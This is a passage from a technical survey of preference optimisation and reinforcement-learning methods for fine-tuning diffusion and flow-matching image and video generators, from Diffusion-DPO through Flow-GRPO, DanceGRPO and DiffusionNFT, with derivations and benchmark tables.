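where B combines β, T and a weight that depends on t. The original version uses errors in the predicted noise, but on the straight-line path these are (1 − t)² times the velocity errors, which only changes the weight.

Diffusion-DPO trains on forward-noised images, as pretraining and forward-process RL do. Each update adds noise to a stored image pair at a random time and computes four predictions, one from the trained model and one from the reference model for each noisy image, without running a sampler.

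### Why the loss can fall while both predictions get worse

Published runs use values of B in the thousands. With B = 2,000 and errors averaged per latent coordinate, small changes in the errors matter.

| Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −0.0003 | +0.0002 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| +0.0005 | +0.0010 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2. The second row shows the intended outcome. In the third row the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image, yet the loss is the same as in the second row, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. This can happen easily because one network handles both images, which often have a lot in common. Pretraining has also already pushed the errors about as low as it could, while nothing limits how far they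 can rise.

A second weakness is that each pair has only one vote. If many people had compared A and D and 65% had chosen D, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.6. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, reaching 0.007 at a margin of 5. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) show this effect by training a small diffusion model with Diffusion-DPO on eight clusters of points in the plane, four of them preferred. The model drifted away from the ideal distribution and collapsed with long training.

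### The original models on Pick-a-Pic

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has over 800,000 usable pairs. Other groups have since tested the released weights. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore from 21.95 to 22.64 and its ImageReward from 0.54 to 0.94. Some increase in PickScore is unsurprising because PickScore was trained on the same kind of user choices as Diffusion-DPO.

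On GenEval, the overall score rose from 53.4% to 59.6%. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 80.8% on prompts with two objects and from 17.8% to 29.5% on prompts with two objects of different colours, but only from 11.0% to 13.3% on relative position. Training used no object detector, so the choices of ordinary users evidently contain some information about composition, though little about where objects should go.

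### D3PO and SPO: preferences along the sampling path

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, published their method, D3PO, in the same month as Diffusion-DPO. D3PO generates new images from a shared starting noise, collects human judgements of the finished pictures, and applies the DPO loss to each of the 20 denoising steps that the sampler took:

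−log σ( β log[p_θ(x^w_{t−Δt}|x^w_t, c)/p_ref(x^w_{t−Δt}|x^w_t, c)] − β log[p_θ(x^l_{t−Δt}|x^l_t, c)/p_ref(x^l_{t−Δt}|x^l_t, c)] ).

D3PO can compute these densities directly, so it does not need to substitute forward noise for the real path. Handling one step at a time also saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that an update on the whole path would take more than 100 GB.

To test D3PO on prompt alignment, Yang and colleagues had 16 people judge 4,000 pairs of images per round for ten rounds, with the previous round's model as the reference each time. Five other people then compared images from four models on 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images alone. D3PO also reduced deformed hands, which the researchers had no reliable way to assess automatically.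 But it needs people to label images in every round, and those labels can't be used to score images for new prompts, as a reward model can.

D3PO also assumes that every step towards the preferred image is better than the matching step towards the rejected one. Liang and colleagues give a counterexample for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", where the preferred image has the better layout but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Applying the preference label to every step also rewards the merged leg.

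Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), developed by Liang and colleagues, builds its preference pairs during sampling. From one noisy image it draws four candidates for the next step, scores them, trains on the best and the worst, and continues from one of the four chosen at random. The candidates share a layout, so they differ only in detail. The scorer is a version of PickScore retrained on noisy images, on the assumption that adding the same noise to two images doesn't change which one is preferred. SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the schedule, where candidates are too hard to compare.

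On SDXL, SPO raised PickScore to 23.06 and ImageReward to 1.08, both above Diffusion-DPO. Ten people who compared the two on 300 prompts chose SPO's image 52.8% of the time overall and 58.3% for visual appeal. SPO reached only 55.2% on GenEval, which is consistent with a method that never compares two layouts. Liang and colleagues state that SPO cannot train flow-matching models because their sampling steps are not random, but this limit looks less firm now that Flow-GRPO has derived an SDE sampler for these models. A more fundamental limitation is that SPO needs a learned scorer at every step, so it loses one of the main attractions of preference optimisation, which is training without a reward model.

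### Diffusion-KTO, MaPO and DMPO: changes to the loss

Preference pairs are inconvenient to collect because someone has to see two images for the same prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a like or a dislike for each image. Lamba and colleagues compare its loss to logistic regression on a score that the diffusion model gives each image. However, a single label does not show how an image compares with others for the same prompt. A mediocre image might get a like on a prompt where most attempts fail and a dislike on an easy one.

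MaPO (margin-aware preference optimisation), also from 2024, removes the reference model. It widens the gap between the winner's and the loser's errors and separately lowers the winner's own error. This halves the number of predictions per update and penalises the bad case in the third row of the table above. But without a reference, the objective has no tilted distribution as its target and no explicit term that keeps the model near its starting point.

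Li and colleagues keep the reference and change how the loss measures a mismatch. They show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises the model for missing anything the target distribution contains. A model that cannot match the target exactly then spreads itself over all of it, including the gaps between good regions. Their method, DMPO, minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ target), which favours concentrating on the main region, with consequences for variety. If u is the margin in the Diffusion-DPO loss, the new loss is

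σ(u) log[σ(u)/(1 − α)] + σ(−u) log[σ(−u)/α].

With α = 0.01, the loss falls from 1.61 at u = 0 to 0.66 at u = 1, reaches zero at u = log 99 ≈ 4.6, and then rises again, so a single vote no longer pushes the margin up indefinitely. But u still depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so DMPO does not prevent both errors from rising.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on three generators. The figures below are mean ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

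| Method | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0.50 | 0.58 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.08 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.53 | – | – |
| MaPO | – | 0.62 | – |
| DMPO | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.25 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-KTO and DMPO seem far ahead of Diffusion-DPO, but so does ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning images. Most of that lead may therefore come from imitating good images. On SDXL, this fine-tuning helps much less, and Diffusion-DPO overtakes it. DMPO scores highest in every column, but its advantage over Diffusion-DPO shrinks to 0.02 on the newest model, so the choice of divergence probably contributes little there.

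### Conflicts between preference dimensions

All of these losses treat a vote as a single overall preference. Someone who prefers an image overall may still think it has the uglier colours, but the Bradley–Terry model combines all such considerations into one number, so training on that vote makes the colours worse. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MCDPO. Four automatic scorers supplement the human label, and the network receives the five outcomes (win, lose or tie) as an extra input. It can therefore learn from one pair that the first image wins on prompt match and loses on aesthetics. At sampling time, the user requests a win on every dimension.

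Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 18% of Pick-a-Pic and averaged the win rates against the original model over six automatic scorers:

| Training pairs | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Only pairs with conflicts | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| Only pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | – |

Conflicts clearly hurt ordinary DPO, but the last row also shows that discarding the conflicting pairs recovers most of the gain without changing the network. Four of the six test scorers also supplied training labels, which inflates the results of both approaches. On the other two, MCDPO led filtered DPO 82.9% to 79.2% by ImageReward, but the two were almost equal, at 76.7% and 76.6%, by MPS, another preference model. MCDPO's main advantage may be that it can use the pairs that filtering discards. Both approaches still need automatic scorers to detect conflicts, so the scorers'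 mistakes affect both.

### Preference training as guidance

Jiang and colleagues accept that DPO overfits and train for less time. They then make up the lost strength during sampling with the same extrapolation as classifier-free guidance:

v = v_ref + w · (v_DPO − v_ref).

This is called preference-guided diffusion (PGD). A contrastive version, cPGD, replaces the DPO loss with the ordinary pretraining loss. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on the winners and another on the losers, then samples with v_ref + w · (v_winners − v_losers). Training the winners' copy never requires raising the error on any image, so cPGD avoids the problem in the third row.

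The table gives win rates against plain SDXL on 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Unlike CLIP, the aesthetic scorer does not use the prompt. The last column averages the win rates from six scorers over these prompts and a second, larger set.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | Aesthetic | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 65.8% | 61.6% | 53.3% | 65.2% |
| MaPO | 55.9% | 68.2% | 50.2% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
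| SPO | 89.4% | 78.8% | 33.3% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| PGD | 78.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| cPGD | 80.0% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 50.9% | 70.8% |

SPO has the highest average but loses two thirds of the CLIP comparisons, which is a good reason to distrust averages across scorers. PGD and cPGD improve on Diffusion-DPO without a similar loss on CLIP. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, though, only cPGD improved the average (68.8%, against 63.8% for Diffusion-DPO and 63.7% for PGD). Guidance also doubles the compute needed for each image unless further training compresses the models into one, and w needs tuning because scores fell when it was much above 6.

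### Fixed pairs and online DPO

The most serious objection to Diffusion-DPO is that its data seem to limit what a newer generator can learn. The images in the second Pick-a-Pic dataset come from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a newer generator may produce better images than either one in a pair.

In theory there is no such ceiling, because with unlimited pairs covering everything the model can produce, the optimum of the DPO loss does not depend on where the pairs came from. Real datasets, however, are finite and constrain the network mainly near the images they contain, so pairs that reject smeared faces do little to improve a model that no longer produces them.

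The evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that the quality of the training images is only a soft limit on the quality of a model's output. Training only on the winning images helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 a lot but SDXL only a little, as expected if a model cannot get far beyond the images it copies. Yet Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's ImageReward from 0.98 to 1.22 with the same older pairs, because each pair gives a direction from loser to winner that a model can follow past both images.

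Online DPO generates new preference pairs throughout training. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) uses it as a baseline. For each prompt, the current model generates eight images, five automatic scorers rank them, and the images with the best and worst average rank become the winner and loser. On SDXL, this raised ImageReward from 0.56 to 1.12. Averaged over the five scorers, the trained model beat the original in 74.2% of comparisons. Training on only the winners made SDXL worse, with a win rate of 43.1%, which supports the idea that the contrast between winner and loser matters more than the quality of the winner.

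These gains look much larger than those from fixed pairs, but the five scorers that grade the results also chose the training pairs, which was not the case for Diffusion-DPO. The filtered pairs of Jang and colleagues give a rough check, because their labels also agree with automatic scorers. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same five scorers, DPO on those existing images averaged 79.1%, and online DPO averaged 74.8%. The two papers use different training and sampling settings, so it means little that the first number is higher. Still, existing images with clean labels seem able to improve this model as much as newly generated ones.

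Old data works well for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because much of Pick-a-Pic is better than the model's own output. The case for fresh samples is stronger with a current generator, because existing datasets don't include the mistakes it makes now. Using fresh samples requires running the sampler during training and having a judge available throughout. Human judges would face the same labelling burden as in D3PO, while automatic judging would bring back the reward model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

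### Preferences that go round in circles

Even perfect, fresh labels may not fit any reward function. Suppose one person ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same reward, so DPO would leave the reference model unchanged, even if that model almost always generated A, which two of the three people like less than C.

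Hu and colleagues look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model can beat more than half the time. (They also include a KL penalty for both sides.) In the example without the penalty, that model produces each image a third of the time. Their method, Diff.-NPO, approaches the equilibrium by having each version of the model compete with the one before. The loss is the online DPO loss with one change: the reference errors give way to a mixture,

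γ · e_ref + (1 − γ) · e_prev,

where e_prev is the error of the previous version. Setting γ = 1 gives online DPO and γ = 0 gives pure self-play. The best results came at γ = 0.5. On SDXL, the average win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 74.2% for online DPO to 77.7%, and on a second prompt set from 72.0% to 77.0%.

The experiment does not show that cycles were the problem, because Hu and colleagues build each training pair from an average rank over eight images, which cannot contain cycles. The moving comparison is a likelier source of the gain, since it lets the model get further from the reference than online DPO does at the same setting. Testing the theory about cycles would require human votes that actually conflict. Diff.-NPO also trains on only two of the eight images it generates for each prompt and uses only their order, so it discards the other six images and the sizes of all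 the gaps.

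## Group-based online RL in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Group-based online RL trains on every image it generates for a prompt, using the differences between their rewards. The rewards can come from any program that returns a number, such as an object counter or a text reader. The method also needs the probability of what the model did, but the probability of a finished image takes too much compute to calculate.

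### DDPO and DPOK: denoising steps as actions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids that computation with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). The standard sampler of an older diffusion model draws every step from a Gaussian, so each step has an exact probability. DDPO treats these steps as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, and the action is the next noisy image. The policy, which gives each possible action its probability, is the model's Gaussian. The only reward is the score of the finished image.

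The policy gradient becomes

∇_θ E[r] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−Δt}|x_t, c) ].

The sum is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole denoising path. Many paths can end in the same image, but averaging the reward over paths gives the same result as averaging it over images. DDPO can therefore make high-reward paths more likely without summing the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same image.

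Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round, each in 50 steps, and made four updates from them. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated model, so DDPO weights each step by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the outdated one. DDPO also normalises each reward by subtracting a running average of the rewards for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation.

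In one experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 never correctly depicted some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably never have helped, because no image would have earned a useful reward, but training on easier prompts improved the results for these harder ones too. The improvement also extended to new animals and activities.

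Ying Fan and colleagues developed DPOK at the same time. They used a similar policy gradient with a KL penalty and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues trained a single model on four of DPOK's prompts without a KL penalty, and after 20,000 scored images it exceeded DPOK's published scores on all four. The two groups used different training settings, so this result is weak evidence about the value of the penalty.

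### From an ODE to an SDE with the same marginals

Flow-matching models normally use an ODE sampler, and DDPO cannot be applied to it directly because x_t fully determines the next point. If an update changes the velocity even slightly, the new model can no longer reach the old next point, so the ratio of new to old probability is useless. The sampler also produces only one continuation from each noisy image, which leaves no alternatives to compare. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, see much of the research on online RL for flow models as a search for ways around such intractable ratios.

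Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, switches to an SDE sampler during training. Fresh noise alone would spread the noisy images out too widely, so the step needs a drift that compensates. Over a short step, Gaussian noise with variance σ_t²Δt changes the density p_t by

+(σ_t²/2) · ∇²p_t · Δt.

Moving every point by (σ_t²/2) · ∇log p_t · Δt, towards denser regions, changes it by

−(σ_t²/2) · ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t) · Δt = −(σ_t²/2) · ∇²p_t · Δt,

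because p_t ∇log p_t = ∇p_t. The two changes cancel, so the distribution at each time (its marginal) stays the same as under the ODE.

The drift can be computed from the trained network's output, so no retraining is necessary before RL starts. On the straight-line path, ∇log p_t = −ε̂/t, where ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. Adding the drift gives the SDE step from the introduction, a Gaussian with mean x_t − Δt · [v_θ + (σ_t²/2t) · ε̂] and standard deviation σ_t√Δt.

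Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7. This schedule has the same shape as the memoryless schedule of Adjoint Matching but only about a quarter of its variance, so finished images keep some trace of their starting noise. With a = 0.1, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and larger values degraded the images until every reward was zero and training failed.

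In the pixel example from reward backpropagation, x_t = 1.0 at t = 0.5 and v = −0.4. An ODE step of 0.1 always leads to 1.04. The noise estimate is 0.8, so the SDE step has a mean of 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.49 × 0.8) ≈ 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 ≈ 0.22. Suppose the sampler draws 1.22 and the finished image scores well. Training then lowers v, which shifts the mean towards 1.22. Reward backpropagation found the same direction from the slope, but here it comes from a random draw, so finding it reliably takes many draws.

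### The Flow-GRPO algorithm

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from language models, where Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Earlier policy-gradient methods often trained a second network to predict the reward to expect, and GRPO replaces this network with the average of a group. Each round of Flow-GRPO has five stages:

1. Generate G images for each prompt with the SDE sampler and keep every noisy latent along the way. Liu and colleagues use G = 24.
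2. Score the finished images.
3. Turn each reward into a group advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation), over the images for that prompt.
4. For each step of each path, compute the ratio ρ = p_θ(x_{t−Δt}|x_t, c)/p_old(x_{t−Δt}|x_t, c), where p_old is the model that generated the images.
5. Update the weights to raise the average, over all images and steps, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A ) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

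The next round starts with fresh images from the updated model.

In the bakery example, the rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.224, so the advantages of images A to D are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every denoising step gets the advantage of the image it led to, so each of D's steps gets 1.34. If the mean were not subtracted, training would push up the probabilities of all four images and favour D only by pushing its probability up more strongly.

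The function clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) keeps the ratio ρ within a small distance κ of 1. The objective stops rising for image D once ρ passes 1 + κ, and for image A once ρ drops below 1 − κ. This limits how far a single batch can push the model. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

Published clip ranges are very small, such as the κ = 0.0001 used in DDPO. In the pixel example, lowering v by 0.01 raises the probability of the drawn value by 0.56%, which is far outside that range. But Flow-GRPO averages the log-probability over all the latent's coordinates. With 65,536 coordinates and random draws, the same 0.01 change in every coordinate typically moves the averaged ratio by only about 0.00002.

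The KL penalty has a simple form because both models use Gaussians with the same variance:

KL = (Δt/2) · [σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t]² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖².

The KL penalty is a weighted squared distance between the velocities predicted by the trained model and the frozen model, so it requires one extra prediction from the frozen model. It limits how far the trained model ends up from its starting point, while clipping only limits the change in each round. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04 for the GenEval and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore.

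Using only relative rewards has two side effects. If all 24 images get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is one reason to give partial credit for counts and spelling. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce the same advantages as the bakery rewards, even if the differences are noise in the scorer.

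### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each reward, using LoRA and images of 512 × 512 pixels. The final versions, all trained with the KL penalty, scored as follows on test prompts:

| Test | Original | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Relative position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
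| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval. The gain in relative position is the most striking, since Diffusion-DPO had barely improved this skill in SDXL. Flow-GRPO's reward checked positions directly, and Liu and colleagues drew more training prompts from the categories where the original model was weakest.

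The training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, but Liu and colleagues removed any that matched a test prompt, including versions with the objects in a different order. Training on 60 kinds of object also raised the model's GenEval score on 20 kinds left out of training, from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on counts of two to four raised its accuracy for five or six objects from 0.13 to 0.48.

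On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, scores rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for two-dimensional layout and from 0.59 to 0.68 for counting, while texture fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be a real gain in composition, although the gain is larger on prompts that resemble the training set.

Flow-GRPO needs new images throughout training, so Liu and colleagues cut the sampler from 40 steps to 10 during training and used all 40 only for testing. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Cutting further to five steps did not reliably save time and sometimes slowed learning. Images generated with so few steps have visible colour shifts and blurred details, but these flaws do little harm because they are similar across a group and the advantage depends only on how the group's images compare.

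### DanceGRPO: more models, tasks and rewards

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method and tested it more widely. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo (for images and video) and SkyReels-I2V, which animates a still picture. Their rewards covered image aesthetics, prompt match, and video appearance and motion, and they also used a pass-or-fail version of the image rewards.

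Xue and colleagues argue that DDPO and DPOK become unstable with more than about 100 prompts. Black and colleagues trained on up to 398, but these were all simple animal names, so the variety of the prompts may matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues used over 10,000 prompts per run. When they applied DDPO's objective to the SDE sampler of a flow model, training diverged.

DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in several settings. It uses a constant noise level of 0.3, groups of 12 images, and no KL penalty by default, since Xue and colleagues saw little difference without one. They train on a random 60% of the steps to save time. The first 30% of steps, nearest to pure noise, contributed most to the reward, but training on these alone did worse than training on every step.

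All the images in a group also start from the same noise. If they started from different noise, D might score higher than A only because its starting noise was better, and training cannot make that noise more likely. With a shared start, every difference in reward comes from noise added during denoising. In video training, different starts led to instability and reward hacking.

Xue and colleagues combined two rewards by adding their advantages, which avoids the problem of mismatched scales. The choice of reward had quite different effects on their two main image models:

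| Model | Training reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training with HPSv2.1 as the only reward improved the older model on every measure but lowered FLUX's GenEval score by ten points. Adding the CLIP reward raised that score above its starting point. The CLIP score is weak evidence of improvement because CLIP was a training reward, but GenEval was not used in training. A preference model may improve a weak generator but make a stronger one worse at following prompts.

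DanceGRPO raised HunyuanVideo's reward for visual quality from 4.51 to 7.03 and its reward for motion from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report the motion gain as 181%, but preference scores have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. They left out the reward for matching the prompt because it was too unstable. The method also learned from a pass-or-fail reward that gave 1 to images with an HPSv2.1 score above 0.28 and 0 to the rest.

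In another experiment, Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion only on the eight best and eight worst images from pools of 16, 64 or 256 per prompt. Larger pools made the reward rise faster per update, but each update required generating up to 16 times as many images.

Research on Flow-GRPO and its variants has grown quickly since mid-2025. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists applications in video, speech, 3D objects and robot control.

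### One final score for every step

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every step of a path the same advantage, so they share D3PO's problem. If image D has an excellent layout but one badly drawn letter, training also rewards the late step that drew the letter.

This error averages out over many images, because the same late step will also appear in paths with poor layouts, but learning is slow as a result. If ten steps contribute equally and independently to the reward, each one explains only 10% of the reward's variance and has a correlation of about 0.32 with it. The other nine steps act as noise when the algorithm estimates the contribution of one.

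Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, remove this noise by randomising one step at a time. To train step k, their method runs the ODE sampler from a shared starting noise to x_k. It then takes an SDE step with a different random draw for each image in the group and finishes every image with the ODE sampler. If the four bakery images came from such a group, their rewards of 0.2 to 0.8 would differ only because of the draw at step k, so their advantages would reflect only that step.

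The method trains only the first half of the steps, where a random draw can still change the picture substantially. All the images in a group share x_k, so the model predicts the velocity there only once for the whole group. However, each trained step needs its own group of finished images, while Flow-GRPO uses a single group for all steps.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the ranking within a group depends on how many steps are used to finish the images. When the number of steps changes, the content stays much the same, but fine details and textures change, and so does the HPSv2.1 score. Their method finishes each image several times with different numbers of steps, computes the advantages separately and adds them. A random draw then gets a high total only if it does well at several levels of detail. The full method needs still more sampling, but Zhou and colleagues report that it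 achieves higher rewards than DanceGRPO.

TempFlow-GRPO, another method from 2025, also branches at chosen steps so that the final score reflects a single random draw, and it gives noisier steps more weight in the loss. MixGRPO uses the SDE sampler for some steps and the ODE sampler for the others. According to Zhou and colleagues, it trains more efficiently than earlier methods and performs comparably. These methods make it clearer which random draw caused a difference in the total score, but none of them can reward a good layout and penalise a bad letter in the same image.

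### Noise left over from SDE sampling

The proof that the SDE has the same marginals as the ODE assumes very small steps, but Flow-GRPO trains with ten large ones, which leave too much noise in the image. DanceGRPO reports that noise levels above 0.3 sometimes produced models whose final images were noisy.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, trace the excess to the coefficients of the step. Any of these samplers moves from time t to an earlier time s by

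x_s = (1 − s) · x̂_0 + b · ε̂ + q · z,

where x̂_0 and ε̂ are the network's estimates of the clean image and the noise, and z is fresh noise. The forward process puts noise of total size s into an image at time s. Independent noises add by their squares, so the step should satisfy b² + q² = s².

Flow-GRPO's step has b = s − Δt·σ_t²/(2t) and q = σ_t√Δt. In the pixel example, t = 0.5 and s = 0.4, so b = 0.351 and q = 0.221. The total is √(0.123 + 0.049) = 0.415 instead of 0.4. The excess in b² + q² is

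Δt² · [σ_t²/t + σ_t⁴/(4t²)],

so doubling the step size at the same t quadruples it. It matters most at the end. With ten equal steps, the last one would add fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 to a latent that should contain none, and the reward model would then judge a slightly grainy image.

Coefficients-preserving sampling, or Flow-CPS, which Wang and Yu introduced in 2025, satisfies the rule by construction:

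b = s · cos(πφ/2) and q = s · sin(πφ/2).

The setting φ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old noise the sampler replaces. At φ = 1/3 and s = 0.4, b is 0.346 and q is 0.2, which combine in quadrature to give a total of exactly 0.4. At s = 0 both terms vanish, so the finished image has no added noise. This also makes the final step deterministic, so a policy gradient cannot train it.

The correction is easy to justify for training images that a reward model will score, but its effect on the trained generator is less certain. Wu, Chen and colleagues caution that the excess noise in Flow-GRPO's formula does not by itself prove worse performance, since the network's estimates are imperfect too. Flow-GRPO also reached 0.95 on GenEval with the uncorrected step. GenEval's detector can count objects in a grainy image, so clean samples probably matter more for rewards that judge texture and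 fine detail.

### Few-step models

Many developers distil their generators, compressing them to run in four steps or fewer. Jia and colleagues described difficulties with two-step models. Each step of a distilled model also covers a wide range of noise levels, which increases the excess noise, and there is little room left to train with fewer steps than the finished model uses.

Flow-CPS leaves φ for the developer to tune, and the same φ applies to every step. Wu, Chen and colleagues choose the split separately for each step with a method called Geo-FSRL. For a given change in velocity, they look for the split that changes the distribution of the next point the least, as measured by the KL divergence between the new and old Gaussians. The clip range and the KL penalty then respond less sharply to the same change in the model. The solution has a simple formula,

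b = s²(1 − t)/(t(1 − s)), with q = √(s² − b²).

For a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.25, b is 0.083 and q is 0.236, so the sampler replaces most of the noise.

Even with the best split, a large step is more sensitive to changes in velocity than a small one. For the same change, the KL divergence is almost three times as large for a step from 0.5 to 0.25 as for a step from 0.35 to 0.25. Geo-FSRL therefore also gives the more sensitive steps less weight in the loss. On four-step versions of the image generator Qwen-Image and the video generator Wan2.1, it reached higher final rewards than Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS, and the trained models still use their original ODE samplers.

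Under the coefficient rule, a policy gradient can train only three steps of a four-step generator and cannot train a one-step generator at all.

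## Forward-process RL in DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching

Forward-process RL needs only finished images and their rewards, so a fast deterministic sampler can make the images and there is no need to store the path. Each update adds fresh noise to an image and lets the reward change the pretraining loss

‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v‖².

Here v is the velocity target, ε − x_0.

### Reward-weighted regression, the forerunner

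The simplest change is to multiply each image's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. Kimin Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image model this way in 2023, using a fixed set of images. The classical weight is exp(r/β). A network trained on reweighted images learns the reweighted distribution, so with this weight and unlimited images from the reference model, the optimum is the reward-tilted distribution. In the bakery example with β = 0.2, the weights of images A to D are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4 : 20, which gives the tilted probabilities from the introduction.

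In the ReFL experiments, however, reward weighting did worse than no fine-tuning. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, point to the lack of negative weights as a likely weakness. Training still teaches the network to draw image A, only less strongly than image D. A smaller β would almost remove A's influence, but then nearly all of the training signal would come from D, and generating and scoring the other images would be wasted effort.

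### DiffusionNFT: splitting the images into good and bad

DiffusionNFT, short for diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, also learns from the bad images. It first turns each raw reward, R, into a number r between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues define it as

r = ½ + ½ · clip[(R − mean R for the prompt)/Z, −1, 1],

where Z is a scale such as the standard deviation of all the rewards. They interpret r as the probability that an image is good. With Z = 0.3, the bakery rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become r = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

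Imagine putting each image into a good pile with probability r and into a bad pile otherwise. The two piles then have their own distributions:

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Good pile | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Bad pile | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

A model that imitated the good pile would already be an improvement. DiffusionNFT gets more out of the same images by looking at the difference between the piles. Take a noisy image x_t and let α be the probability that the picture behind it is good. Squared-error training makes a network predict an average, so the current model's velocity is a mixture of the velocities that would suit each pile,

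v_old = α · v_good + (1 − α) · v_bad.

Rearranging gives

Δ = α · (v_good − v_old) = (1 − α) · (v_old − v_bad).

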